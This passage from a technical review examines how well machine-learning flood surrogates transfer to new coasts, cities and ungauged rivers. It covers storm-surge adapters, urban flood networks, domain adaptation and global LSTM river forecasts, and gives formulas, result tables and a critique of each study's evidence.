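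Fine-tuning on the output of climate models brought the network closer to the simulator. Longo and colleagues report that, when given future weather, the network closely reproduced the simulator's response, including the projected trends in extreme surges. In a 2026 Claims Journal article for insurers, *Can AI Help Coastal Cities Prepare for Rising Seas And Extreme Events?*, the researchers conclude that AI can reliably project rare extreme sea levels.

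This is better evidence about a changing climate than the CASPIAN-v2 test, because wind and pressure change together as they would in a real climate. But the comparison runs only to mid-century, when the shift is still moderate, and the training data already include climate projections, so the future storms may not be far outside the training range. The test also measures agreement with the simulator, not with real surges. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Projecting storm surge extremes with a deep learning surrogate model* (2025), reports that accuracy on extremes depends heavily on the loss function and the training data, much as it does for river models.

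*Projecting U.S. coastal storm surge risks and impacts with deep learning* (Rice, Balaguru and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate for surges from tropical cyclones. These storms are rare at any one place, so estimating the risk along the US coast, now and in a future climate, takes a very large number of simulated storms. A fast surrogate makes that many runs practical, but any error it makes on the strongest storms carries into the whole risk estimate.

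### A small module that compares land with water

Hassan, Karapetyan and Madanat (2026) report the most detailed test of transfer between coasts in *A Model-Agnostic Physics-Guided Adapter*. They built the Physics Adapter, a module that replaces the last step of a flood network, and attached it to 12 networks of very different designs. Eight work on a regular grid, as CASPIAN does. The other four, three of them graph networks, work on the individual points of the simulator's mesh.

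The networks receive a map of wall protection, the ground elevation, the land cover and a mask that marks which cells count. They do not receive the sea level, so a higher sea is a response shift, as it was for the first CASPIAN. Each fine-tuned copy works for only one sea level.

For each location, the adapter first estimates whether the water reaches the ground:

p = σ((η + β − z) / τ)

Here z is the ground elevation in metres, and η is a reference water level that the adapter learns for the whole coast. The network computes the correction β separately for each location, for example to account for a wall. The function σ is the S-shaped curve used in an LSTM's gates, so p is close to 1 where the corrected water level is well above the ground and close to 0 where it is well below. The temperature τ sets how sharply p changes between 0 and 1.

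Two branches then predict the peak water level, and a gate g between 0 and 1 mixes them:

physics branch = p × max(0, η + ψ)

data branch = max(0, a)

prediction = g × physics branch + (1 − g) × data branch

The network also computes ψ, *a* and *g* for each location. In the one network that generates its maps by diffusion, the data branch adds *a* to the generated map. The data branch can represent effects that elevation doesn't explain. Training starts with *g* at about 0.95, and a penalty discourages the network from relying on the data branch alone.

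With the starting values for San Francisco Bay, η = 3.0 and τ = 0.5, the network might compute β = −0.8, ψ = −0.5 and a = 1.6 for a location 1.5 metres above the zero of the elevation map. Then p = σ((3.0 − 0.8 − 1.5) / 0.5) = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80. The physics branch gives 0.80 × 2.5 = 2.0 metres, and the prediction is 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 1.98 metres. If the ground were at 4.5 metres, p would be about 0.01 and the physics branch would give less than 3 centimetres, so the location would stay almost dry.

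The adapter doesn't conserve water or calculate how it flows. The comparison with elevation also ignores whether a low-lying place is connected to the sea, so the network has to learn a correction for every hollow that stays dry. With τ at 0.5, an error in the elevation map that moves the ground from half a metre below the corrected water level to half a metre above it lowers p from 0.73 to 0.27.

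### Ten ways to retrain a network

Hassan and colleagues tested how well each network transferred between San Francisco Bay and Abu Dhabi in both directions, and from 1.0 metre of sea-level rise in San Francisco Bay to 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They used 0, 1, 3, 5 or 10 simulations from the new setting for retraining, and repeated each few-shot test with eight different draws of simulations.

They also varied which parts of the network they retrained. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights that the design leaves trainable, which risks fitting a handful of floods too closely. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning keeps nearly all the weights fixed and trains a small number of new or selected ones. The study used three such methods. LoRA adds a correction to a layer's weight matrix W in the form of two thin matrices, A and B:

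W_new = W + (16 / 8) × B × A

B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, these two thin matrices have only 8,192 weights, compared with 262,144 in the layer itself. BitFit retrains only selected offsets, the constants that a layer adds to its output, and IA³ trains multipliers for the signals inside the network. The last approach retrains only the final prediction step. The team tested each of the five approaches with and without the adapter, for a total of ten configurations.

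The adapter is tiny. It has 294 or 438 parameters in the grid networks, which is at most 0.08% of the whole model, and 4,358 in the other four.

### Why a single simulation reversed the ranking

With no simulations from the new setting, the networks without the adapter had a lower RMSE, averaging 0.674 metres across the 12 networks and four transfers, compared with 0.856 metres with the adapter. With one simulation, all five approaches with the adapter had lower errors than all five without it, and they still did with 3, 5 and 10. The best approach, full fine-tuning with the adapter, had an RMSE of 0.169 metres with 10 simulations.

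The poor start is probably due to the reference level η, which is specific to the coast where the adapter was trained. It starts at 3.0 metres for San Francisco Bay and 5.0 metres for Abu Dhabi. For land at 4 metres, with τ = 0.5 and no corrections, Abu Dhabi's starting level gives p = 0.88, and the physics branch predicts a water level of 4.4 metres. San Francisco's gives p = 0.12 and a prediction of 0.36 metres. Training changes these starting values, but a network moved to another coast still uses the old coast's reference level on the new terrain. One simulated flood is enough to show roughly what the new coast's level is.

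Some of the improvement from zero simulations to one may come from updated input normalisation rather than retraining. Before retraining with one or more simulations, the adapter updates the averages and variances it uses to normalise its inputs. This step needs only the input maps, not the simulated floods, but the team skipped it when there were no simulations. A zero-shot test that included the update would show how much it contributes.

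For a higher sea on the same coast, a user could do something even simpler and add the extra rise to η by hand, for example half a metre if the sea rises by another half metre. The ten approaches don't include this correction, which needs no simulations, so the study can't show whether using ten simulations works better.

With three simulations, the adapter reduced RMSE by 22.9% under full fine-tuning, by 15.4% on average for the parameter-efficient methods and by 11.5% when only the last step changed. Across all numbers of simulations, retraining only the adapter gave a slightly lower RMSE than full fine-tuning without it (0.406 metres against 0.420). When data are this scarce, the choice of parameters to adjust can matter more than their number.

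### New coasts and new sea levels separately

The averages combine two quite different tasks. The study's appendix separates them, with RMSE in metres averaged over all 12 networks and all numbers of simulations, including zero:

| Parts retrained | San Francisco to Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi to San Francisco | 1.0 m to 0.5 m | 1.0 m to 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, no adapter | 0.611 | 0.623 | 0.179 | 0.269 |
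| Whole network with adapter | 0.434 | 0.540 | 0.167 | 0.240 |
| Parameter-efficient, no adapter | 0.680 | 0.706 | 0.186 | 0.282 |
| Parameter-efficient with adapter | 0.499 | 0.599 | 0.182 | 0.273 |
| Last step only, no adapter | 0.690 | 0.624 | 0.197 | 0.303 |
| Adapter only | 0.509 | 0.620 | 0.197 | 0.300 |

The adapter helped most in the move to Abu Dhabi, where it reduced errors by 26 to 29%. In the opposite direction, the reduction was 13 to 15% for the first two approaches and almost zero for the third. For new sea levels it was between 0 and 11%, and LoRA did slightly better without the adapter at 0.5 metres. These figures include the zero-simulation case, where the adapter does worse, so they understate its benefit when there is at least one simulation.

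Moving up to 1.5 metres was harder than moving down to 0.5 metres in every row, as it was for CASPIAN-v2. Some of this is expected because a higher sea floods more land to a higher level, leaving more room for error, but upward is still the direction that matters to planners.

The lower errors for new sea levels don't show that a higher sea is a minor problem, because the six test layouts, as in the CASPIAN-v2 test, each have a wall on only one of 30 segments. With three or more simulations, the training set always includes the run with no walls, and its flood should be close to the correct one for all six layouts. Copying that run would be a useful baseline, but it isn't among the ten approaches.

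RMSE can also hide errors in where the flood goes. Dry land counts as zero, so if the network predicts a 3-metre flood at a location that stays dry, the error there is 3 metres. If 5% of locations had this error and the rest were perfect, the RMSE would be 0.67 metres, about the same as for the plain networks with no simulations.

Hassan and colleagues retrained VM-UNet, the most accurate of the 12 networks on its home coast, with three simulations and used it to map one test flood on each coast. Without the adapter, full fine-tuning overestimated the flooded area in Abu Dhabi by 63.5%, with false flooding across dry land far from the shore, and LoRA overestimated it by 26.3%. With the adapter, the error was 13.3% for full fine-tuning and 7.8% for the best parameter-efficient method. In San Francisco Bay, the error was within 5% for all four versions.

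One flood per coast is weak evidence, but the Abu Dhabi case is consistent with the formula, which keeps high ground dry unless the network computes a large correction. The case also shows why planners should ask for other measures besides RMSE. Across all the transfers, LoRA without the adapter gave VM-UNet a lower RMSE than any parameter-efficient method with the adapter, but in this case it produced the worse flood outline.

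### Problems with the averages and the simulation count

When each network uses its best approach, four of the 12 account for about 63% of the summed transfer error. These are the three graph networks and Transolver++, which also works on individual points. Even on the coasts where they trained, their RMSE was 0.30 to 0.34 metres, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for the grid networks. With ten simulations, the grid networks came close to 0.1 metres and the other four levelled off near 0.3, so the best average of 0.169 isn't typical of either group.

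Part of this gap may come from the scoring. On the coasts used for training, the graph network MeshGraphNet had an R² of 0.927 and the grid network ConvNeXt V2 had 0.922. R² uses the same formula as NSE, here applied across locations, so if both networks were scored at the same locations, a slightly higher R² should mean a slightly lower RMSE. But MeshGraphNet's RMSE was more than three times ConvNeXt V2's. Averaging over floods can weaken this relationship, but such a large difference suggests that the grid networks' scores include many more dry points, although the team reports scoring all networks at the same locations. The team advises comparing RMSE mainly within each family of networks. Any such scoring difference doesn't affect comparisons of the same network with and without the adapter.

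A truly new coast would also need more simulations than the count of target simulations includes. CASPIAN-v2's protection map needs only distances to the shoreline, but the adapter study's map shows which walls protect each location according to the simulator. The team built it by comparing runs with no walls, with all walls, and with single walls added or removed. The two baseline runs plus one run for each added wall come to 19 simulations for Abu Dhabi and 32 for San Francisco Bay. At three days each, the Abu Dhabi runs alone would take eight weeks if run one after another.

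This map also gives the networks much of the new coast's flood outline as an input, even with zero target simulations. It marks a location that stays dry without any walls as depending on none, and one that floods even with all of them in place as exposed. The runs with no walls and with all walls are also among the geographic test cases. All ten approaches share this advantage, so their ranking is still informative, but their errors are probably lower than a planner would see on a coast with no simulations at all.

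### Neighbouring bays in Texas

In *Storm Surge in Color*, Zhao, Cerrone and colleagues (2025) found better transfer without any retraining. They used 446 simulated tropical cyclones to train a network on three parts of the Texas coast: Galveston Bay, Corpus Christi and South Padre Island. The network is a convolutional LSTM, which keeps a separate memory for every cell of a map. It takes in the past 12 hours of water levels, the wind and the depth of the sea floor, and predicts water levels for the next 48 hours.

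The team then applied it to two bays that were not in the training data. Baffin Bay lies between Corpus Christi and South Padre Island, and Matagorda Bay lies between Galveston and Corpus Christi. The table gives the median R² at the forecast hour when it was lowest:

| Location | Lowest median R² |
|---|---|
| The three training areas together | 0.969 |
| Baffin Bay | 0.935 |
| Matagorda Bay | 0.829 |

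The network became less accurate but remained useful. Training on several bays seems to have been essential. For a storm at Corpus Christi, a network trained only on Galveston Bay got the timing, height and location of the surge wrong. Galveston Bay is shallower, so the same wind piles up more water there.

Both test bays lie between training areas and resemble them in shape and depth, so the test is closer to interpolation along one coast than to a move from California to the Gulf. The network also received the true wind for all 48 hours, where a forecaster would have only a prediction, and the simulator's water levels for the first 12 hours, which a forecaster might lack.

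Hurricane Ike, which struck Texas in 2008, was a harder test. At Corpus Christi the surge mostly stayed below 2.5 metres, and the network predicted it well. In Galveston Bay the surge exceeded 5 metres in many places, and the network badly underestimated it even though it had trained on that bay. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training data that didn't include such levels. Their encoding is at least part of the problem. They encoded water levels as colours on a scale from 0 to 2.5 metres, so no colour represents a higher level. They set the top of the scale at the 80th percentile of the simulated surges, so about a fifth of the simulated values were above it. Developers can find this limit in advance, as they can with an LSTM's maximum flow, and here a longer scale would raise it.

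### What a transferable model needs

The Texas network and the Physics Adapter both use quantities that have the same meaning on every coast, such as wind, depth and elevation. Hassan and colleagues cite Daramola and others, who argue that transferable coastal models need a structure that reflects how water moves, because statistical similarity between two coasts isn't enough. The results from Hassan and colleagues partly support this. Comparing the land with the local water level improved transfer to Abu Dhabi considerably, but only after a simulation had supplied that level.

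Elevation also leaves out many differences between coasts. Barrier islands can shelter the water behind them, and friction along an estuary delays the peak as it travels upstream from the mouth, sometimes by hours or even days. The adapter predicts only the highest water level, not when it arrives, so it can help to plan a seawall but not to time an evacuation.

Training on more coasts might also help, as training on more catchments helped river models. The adapter study never trained a network on several coasts and then moved it to another. It compares multiple networks, but its evidence on geographic transfer comes from one pair of coasts, both modeled with the same simulator.

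## Mapping floods in a city the model has never seen

Much of a coastal flood depends on a single number, the sea level, and this helps the Physics Adapter learn a new coast from one simulation. Rainwater in a city has no common level. It runs down streets and collects in hollows, each filling to its own depth, so a network has to learn how the terrain directs the water. Surrogates now do this well for new storms in a city they were trained on. In a new city, they find many of the places where water collects but get the depths wrong, unless developers supply at least one simulated flood from that city.

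### New storms in a known city

In *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP*, Garofalo, Limardo and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for Forlì, a city in northern Italy that flooded badly in May 2023. From river levels and rain, it predicts the average water depth in each of 659 polygons at 20-minute intervals over three days. The team simulated 24 recorded events as they happened, plus eight variants of each, made by multiplying the river's rise and the rain by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. They tested the surrogate on 38 other recorded events.

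The CSI averaged 0.934 at a depth of 5 centimetres and 0.844 at 30 centimetres. On the two largest test floods, it fell to 0.808 and 0.820 at 5 centimetres. The average includes polygons that a river crosses, which hold water in every event. When the team counted only water above each polygon's level in the mildest training event, the CSI at the flood's peak was still good, at 0.840.

None of the 38 test events was a record flood. The team put every event in which a river gauge passed its highest alert threshold into the training set, so the test measures how well the surrogate handles new combinations of rain and river level within the range of its training data.

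The scores also measure agreement with the simulator. The simulator itself had a CSI of 0.6 against the official map of the May 2023 flood, although that flood was one of four the team used to calibrate its river inflows. The simulator has no storm drains, and its levees can overflow but not breach, although some real levees breached in 2023.

A high score in Forlì is weak evidence that the network would work in another city, because all 216 simulations used the same terrain. The network receives elevation, slope and roughness, but with fixed terrain these inputs can serve as labels for the polygons. The network could therefore score well either by learning how low ground collects water or by memorising how each of the 659 polygons responds to rain and river level. Only a test on other terrain can distinguish these explanations, and the team names training on several cities as the next step.

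### Why terrain transfers only in part

Networks that map streets in fine detail usually process a city in small patches, typically 256 by 256 metres, because a whole city at that resolution takes too much memory. In a storm of 46 mm, about 3,000 cubic metres of rain fall on each patch. If half a square kilometre of hillside drains into a patch and half the rain there runs off, another 11,500 cubic metres flow in. Two patches with identical terrain can therefore flood very differently, but a network that receives only the patch has to predict the same flooding for both.

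A wider view solves this problem, but it does not supply missing inputs. Suppose 46 mm of rain falls in an hour on two cities with the same terrain, and the drains remove 20 mm in one and 40 mm in the other. The same rain and terrain then leave 26 mm on the streets of the first city and 6 mm on those of the second, which is a response shift. A network trained on the first city can learn the typical effect of its drains from the training floods, even without a map of them, but it will then apply the same effect to the second city. Culverts and underpasses cause the same problem when the elevation map omits them.

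The terrain can also lie outside the training range, as it did at Kohlfurth on the Wupper, where all the ground was lower than in the training area. Developers can avoid this problem by giving the network height differences within a patch instead of absolute heights. Slopes or street patterns that were absent from the training area are harder to deal with.

### From Zurich to Lucerne and Singapore

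Cache, Gomez and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Enhancing generalizability of data-driven urban flood models by incorporating contextual information*. They trained a network on part of Zurich at a resolution of 1 metre, using 18 simulated one-hour storms with return periods from 2 to 100 years. For each patch, the network also receives two coarser maps centred on it, 512 and 1,024 metres across, so its input covers 16 times the area of the patch alone. An attention mechanism combines the three maps by learning how strongly each part of the surroundings affects the patch, and a recurrent network processes the rainfall.

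In Zurich, the RMSE for the heaviest storm was 4.5 centimetres in places where the water was more than 10 centimetres deep. The team then applied the network to Lucerne, which has similar mountainous terrain, and to Singapore, which is much flatter. They tested it both without retraining and after retraining on one simulated storm from each city. The retraining storm averaged 31 mm an hour, and the test storm averaged 46 mm an hour.

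| City | Simulations for retraining | CSI at 10 cm | CSI at 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucerne | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Lucerne | 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Singapore | 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

A CSI of 0.50 means one error for every correct flooded cell, and a CSI of 0.32 means about two. Without retraining, the network identified many of the places where water collects but underestimated its depth, so too few cells reached 30 centimetres. Retraining corrected much of this, but the RMSE in wet places was still 17 centimetres in Lucerne and 10 in Singapore, two to four times the error in Zurich.

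The team's input scaling may explain why depths transferred worse than locations. They rescaled each patch separately to values from −1 to 1, so doubling every height in a patch would barely change the inputs, although the hollows could hold twice as much water. The team also tried scaling across the whole city, but that squeezed each patch into a narrow band of values and made the predictions considerably worse.

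The elevation maps of Lucerne and Singapore include buildings but Zurich's doesn't, so the network was tested on walls and street channels that were absent from its training data. It scored about the same in Lucerne and Singapore, even though Singapore's terrain is much less like Zurich's and its map has half the resolution.

One simulation yields many training examples because it covers the whole city. The team took 620 training patches from the single flood map of Lucerne and 450 from that of Singapore. After retraining, however, they are again testing the network on a new storm over terrain it has already seen, as in Forlì. The improved scores therefore don't measure how well the network would do in a third city that has no simulation.

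The choice of storm for retraining also matters. Cache and colleagues found that in Lucerne, retrained networks performed better on storms lighter than the retraining storm than on heavier ones. In Singapore, it made little difference whether the new storm was lighter or heavier. A developer who can run only one simulation should probably choose a heavy storm.

Real cities are likely to be harder than this test. It used the same simulator and the same set of storms for all three cities. Each storm had a single peak, while Singapore also gets intense storms of up to two hours. The simulations represented drains only in a simplified way, so the experiment barely tested transfer between cities with different drainage. Cache and colleagues warn that the network may transfer poorly to places where drains strongly affect flooding.

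### Networks that learn how water moves between neighbours

A physical simulator works in any city because it applies the same rule everywhere: the water in a cell changes by whatever crosses its sides. Bentivoglio (2026), in *Modelling Floods via Graph Neural Networks*, gives neural networks a similar structure. Each cell of the mesh becomes a node with links to its neighbours, and a layer of the network updates all the nodes. In outline,

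new state of i = old state of i + Σⱼ F(state of i, state of j, shape of the side between them)

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of cell i. The state includes the terrain and the current water. Training sets F, which is the same for every cell, so the network has less opportunity to memorise a particular street.

Each layer of the network passes information only one cell further. If the cells are 100 metres wide and the water moves at 1 metre per second, the water crosses 36 cells in an hour, so a network with hourly time steps would need about 36 layers. Bentivoglio found that longer time steps did require more layers. A later version of his network adds coarser copies of the mesh, on which each layer passes information further.

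Bentivoglio trained his first network on floods from broken dikes in artificial landscapes, then tested it on new breach locations and larger areas. He transferred the later version to dike ring 15, a real area in the Netherlands enclosed by flood defences, using some breaches there for further training and others for testing. A breach sends water across open land from one point, so these tests are weaker evidence of how the networks would handle rain falling on a whole city.

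A local rule can also go wrong in new places, because F has only been fitted to the slopes and depths in the training data. The rule leaves out drains unless developers add them. The network also starts each prediction from the previous one, so small errors can grow. According to Behroozi, Lawson and Shen (2026), in *Physically Anchored Multi-Resolution Neural Operator Framework for Flood Inundation Prediction*, many surrogates struggle to follow a whole flood through time while staying physically consistent at different scales. In the Physics Adapter study, three graph networks were among the least accurate models even on the coasts where they had been trained.

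Fourier neural operators break a map down into waves of different lengths and learn how to adjust the longer ones, so a single layer can connect distant parts of a city. *Rapid Flood Inundation Forecast Using Fourier Neural Operator* (2023) trained one on three areas of Houston and applied it to a fourth. The network adapted well without retraining, but the test used the same storms as the training, and the network's inputs include recent maps of water depth. These maps show where the water already is, much of which the network would otherwise have to infer from unfamiliar terrain. In a test within one area, the CSI dropped significantly when the network received only the rain.

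The Forlì surrogate is a geometry-informed neural operator. A graph network converts the irregular polygons to a regular grid, Fourier layers spread information across it, and a second graph network converts the result back. This design can handle a mesh of any shape, but its predictions may still be wrong on new terrain.

### Fine-tuning and its side effects

*Urban Flood Modeling and Forecasting With Deep Neural Operator and Transfer Learning* (Xu, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adapting a neural operator to a new urban setting. Ordinary fine-tuning made it more accurate there. Domain adaptation kept it accurate in both the old and the new settings, even with few simulated floods from the new one.

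Keeping a network accurate on the old city can help even when only the new city needs a flood map. A handful of new simulations covers only a few storms, while the old data may contain many more, including heavier ones. If the network becomes less accurate on the old city as it trains on the new one, it can also lose what it learned there about heavy rain.

*FloodForecaster* (Taghizadeh, Zandsalimi and colleagues, 2025) adapted a geometry-informed neural operator from one stretch of river to another by making the network's internal representations of the two similar. According to the code's documentation, the network first learns from plentiful simulations of the original stretch, called the source. Its early layers turn the terrain, inflow and current state of the water into intermediate numbers called features, and its later layers turn the features into depths and velocities.

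Training then continues on simulations from both the source and the new stretch, the target. A small additional network, the domain classifier, receives the features and learns to tell which stretch they came from. The early layers learn to make this difficult while still predicting the flood. For each weight θ in those layers, the update is

θ ← θ − μ × (∂L_flood/∂θ − λ × ∂L_domain/∂θ)

Here L_flood is the error in the flood prediction, L_domain is the classifier's error, μ is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the classifier influences the features. The minus sign in front of λ, known as gradient reversal, moves θ in the direction that increases the classifier's error. For example, suppose raising θ increases the flood error at a rate of 0.2 and the classifier's error at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so θ goes up. This makes the flood prediction slightly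 worse, but the features then contain less information about where they came from.

If the classifier does no better than chance, the features from the two stretches probably have similar distributions. The later layers, which were trained mostly on source floods, then receive target features within the range covered in training.

This reduced the error on the new stretch by about 75% compared with standard fine-tuning, using as few as 10 simulations of that stretch. Taghizadeh's project page, *Geometry-Informed Neural Operators for Flood Forecasting*, adds that the network retained what it had learned from the source stretch. However, floods enter both river stretches from upstream, so the result may not carry over to floods caused by rain in a new city.

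Alignment reduces input shift, but it can't remove response shift. If two cities have similar terrain but different drains, their features may already match even though their floods differ. Alignment can also make predictions worse by removing useful information. Slope affects how deep the water gets, but alignment can push the early layers to discard it because it would help a classifier distinguish a steep city from a flat one. Training on flood errors from the target simulations counteracts this, which is one reason to include at least a few of those simulations.

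Alignment may not account for the whole gain. The example configuration in the code's documentation sets the weight of the classifier's loss to zero. If the code uses this weight as its name suggests, alignment is off by default and the second stage is joint training on both stretches. Keeping source floods in the training data could by itself prevent much of the forgetting that makes standard fine-tuning worse.

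### Training on more terrain

Developers can also train a model on many places from the start, hoping that a new place will resemble some of them. Cache and colleagues describe an earlier model by Guo and others that adapted to new catchments in a test across 656 of them in Switzerland. But it didn't take rainfall as an input, so it could only map the one storm in its training data.

More recent work varies both the terrain and the flood. *Deep Learning Methodology for Scalable Emulation of Hydrodynamic Flood Simulations* (2025) uses simulations of several kinds of arid terrain, and notes that many models still fail to generalise across diverse landscapes. In *Transferable Deep Learning Flood Inundation Mapping Trained on LISFLOOD-FP Simulations*, Nikrou (2026) trained a network on three sites with eight simulated floods each. The network closely matched the simulator's flood extent at two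 new sites without training on simulations from either. The abstract gives no scores and doesn't report depths, which were the weak point in Lucerne and Singapore.

Progress since 2024 is hard to measure because each team uses its own places, floods and scores. Cache and colleagues called for shared benchmarks, and developers have begun to supply them. Xu and colleagues used a benchmark for urban floods, and the *LarNO Dataset* combines simulations of a district of Shenzhen with a second catchment meant for zero-shot tests. The clearest advance is in adapting a network without losing what it had already learned. None of the published results covered here shows accurate depths in a new city without any simulations of that city.

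### From Iowa to Europe, Ghana and the Red River

*Data-driven Super-Resolution of Flood Inundation Maps using Synthetic Simulations* (Aravamudan, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer over much longer distances, but on an easier task. Some satellites photograph floods daily, but only at low resolution. The team trained three networks to turn coarse maps, which show the share of each 300-metre cell that is under water, into maps with 30-metre cells. The training data were all from simulated river floods in Iowa. The team then tested the networks on real floods, without retraining, and compared them with standard interpolation, which smooths between cells and needs no training.

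The scores are the percentage of small cells that each method classified correctly, counting only places where between 25% and 85% of the coarse cell was under water:

| Floods | Best network | Best interpolation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, simulated | 80.33% | 73.72% | 6.61 |
| Iowa, Cedar River | 73.31% | 70.25% | 3.06 |
| Iowa, Des Moines River | 73.34% | 70.89% | 2.45 |
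| Western Europe | 83.27% | 78.38% | 4.89 |
| Ghana, Nasia River | 73.97% | 73.50% | 0.47 |
| Red River, North America | 72.32% | 71.55% | 0.77 |

The networks' gain over interpolation is more informative than their raw accuracy, because some floods are easier to sharpen than others. By this measure, the networks transferred well to Western Europe but barely improved on interpolation in Ghana or on the Red River, and one of the three did worse than interpolation in both places. Within Iowa, moving from simulated to real floods cut the gain by more than half, so that change can matter as much as a change of continent.

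Aravamudan and colleagues attribute the pattern to climate and geography, and class Western Europe as similar to Iowa and the other two regions as different. Climate is a doubtful explanation for the Red River result. The river runs through the northern United States, much closer to Iowa than Western Europe is, and its region shares Iowa's cold continental climate, while Western Europe's is milder. The shape of the floodplain may matter more, but the networks don't receive elevation data, and the study includes too few floods to separate the causes. The Ghana result also comes from only 31 image samples.

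This task is easier than predicting a flood from rain, because the coarse map already shows roughly where the water is. The team also made the coarse maps by averaging the fine ones, so they lack the sensor errors of a real satellite image. The networks still gained very little in two regions, which suggests that even the fine-scale outline of a flood depends on the place.

### What a new simulation costs

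Published methods for mapping flood depths in a new location need between one new simulation (Cache and colleagues' network) and about ten (FloodForecaster). These numbers aren't directly comparable, since the first is for rain across a city and the second is for floods along a river. They are also a poor guide to computing time, which depends on the simulator.

In Forlì, a simulation takes about 55 seconds on a graphics processor, so all 216 would take a little over three hours, and training the surrogate took four and a half. A similar city that already had such a simulator could train a surrogate from scratch in a day, so transfer would save very little time. Where each simulation takes days, as on the Abu Dhabi coast, a surrogate is practical only if it can be trained with ten simulations instead of 200.

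Setting up the simulator is often the harder part. Garofalo and colleagues used a laser survey of the terrain, measurements of the river channels and levees, and twenty years of gauge records. Both fine-tuning and FloodForecaster's form of alignment assume that someone has already set up a simulator for the new city. A city without one has to use the network without either adjustment. In Lucerne and Singapore, the unadjusted network made about two errors for every cell it correctly mapped as more than 30 centimetres deep.

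## Global forecasts for rivers without gauges and cities without flood records

Few places have their own flood simulator. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a few per cent of the world's catchments have a gauge, and that countries with larger economies have more flow data in public archives. Google therefore trains one network on thousands of gauged rivers and also runs it on rivers without gauges. Its first global model predicted ordinary floods better than the standard physics-based system at most test gauges, but it missed most rare floods, and the evidence on its performance is weakest for the countries with the least data.

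### How one network serves many rivers

A global model receives weather data and fixed attributes of each catchment, also called descriptors. Google's newest river model, which Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) present in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, uses 92 descriptors, which cover elevation, soil, forest, glaciers, population, roads, aridity and the share of precipitation that falls as snow, among other things. *AIFL*, the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses 203.

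In an LSTM, the descriptors help to set the gates, so the same rain can produce a different response in each catchment. Take a much simplified output gate that depends only on the day's rain in millimetres and the share of clay in the soil:

o = σ(0.03 × rain + 2 × clay − 2)

On a day with 40 mm of rain, the network's gate opens to 0.35 where the soil is 10% clay and to 0.65 where it is 70% clay. The network interpolates between these values, so the gate opens to 0.50 in a catchment with 40% clay, even if nobody has measured its flow.

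With many descriptors, few new catchments lie between known ones on every descriptor. If each of the 92 could only be high or low, there would still be about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations, and Google has about 16,000 gauges. Far fewer combinations occur in nature because many descriptors rise and fall together, but an unseen catchment can still combine familiar values in a new way. As with the polygons in Forlì, the network can also use the descriptors to identify the rivers it trained on and memorise them. The ECMWF team acknowledges that this may explain part of its larger network's slightly higher score.

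Some catchment descriptors are averages of past weather, which climate change makes outdated. If a planner leaves them unchanged in a projection for 2080, the network receives a cool catchment's descriptors with a warm catchment's weather. Updating them makes the catchment resemble a warmer place in the training data, which may also be sunnier, as in Wi and Steinschneider's comparison.

### What the descriptors leave out

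Google's list includes the volume and area of reservoirs but not how operators run them, which matters because a half-empty reservoir can absorb a flood that a full one would pass downstream. The list also gives the irrigated area but not how much water farmers pump. One of its measures of human influence dates from 1993 and another from 2009, so neither reflects anything built after 2009. Any of these gaps can cause response shifts.

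Catchment averages also leave out differences between locations within the catchment. For example, rain near the outlet reaches the gauge sooner than rain in the hills, but both can give the same average. In *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping*, Gauch describes a remedy that runs the LSTM on smaller connected parts of a catchment and uses another model to pass the water between them.

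The Limpopo basin in southern Africa has at least 345 dams, long dry spells and few gauges. Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin*, trained LSTMs on 53 gauges, all of them in South Africa, and tested them on later years at the same gauges:

| Inputs | Median NSE | Gauges with NSE below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at the gauge | −0.378 | 41 |
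| Rain and other weather | −0.694 | 36 |
| Catchment-average weather and descriptors | 0.109 | 16 |

Descriptors probably helped, but the third model also received weather averaged over the catchment, which may explain part of the improvement. Even at its best gauge, that model's NSE was only about 0.48.

The team trained models on a single gauge just below Hartbeespoort Dam. Adding satellite measurements of the reservoir's water level raised the NSE from 0.313 to 0.416. Using descriptors instead gave 0.383, and the team didn't try the two together. The model trained on all 53 gauges, with descriptors, scored only 0.264 here, although training on many rivers usually helps. Its inputs don't include how each dam operates, so what it learns from other rivers may not apply to this one.

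The study fairly represents what local data alone can support in such a basin. It is weaker evidence about global models, because Tlhomole and colleagues had 53 gauges instead of thousands and gave the network 30 days of past weather, while Google uses 365.

### Withheld gauges, continents and climate zones

Nearing and colleagues (2024) provided the first strong evidence that one network can forecast floods on ungauged rivers worldwide. To test the network on rivers it had not trained on, they divided 5,680 gauges at random into ten groups and predicted each group with an LSTM trained on the other nine. They also kept each test period at least a year away from the training data. They compared the LSTM with GloFAS, which had an advantage because its developers had calibrated it on 1,144 of the gauges.

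The team scored floods with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The LSTM had a higher F1 than GloFAS at 70% of gauges for 2-year floods, 60% for 5-year floods and 49% for 10-year floods. The two tied at another 27% of gauges for 10-year floods. For floods with return periods of one to five years, the LSTM's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. The LSTM's reliability varied widely by region, with an average F1 for 5-year floods of 0.46 in the south-west Pacific and 0.21 in South America.

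Withholding random groups of gauges is a lenient test, because a withheld gauge may have a neighbour on the same river in the training data. The team therefore also withheld whole river systems, continents and climate zones. A withheld continent can share its climates with the rest of the world, but withholding a climate zone can put the climate descriptors outside the training range. In the climate-zone test, GloFAS did about as well as the LSTM on some measures, which shows that much of the LSTM's lead depends on having similar climates in its training data. The result doesn't show that GloFAS extrapolates better, because these measures cover the whole flow record rather than floods, and GloFAS had calibration gauges in some of the withheld zones.

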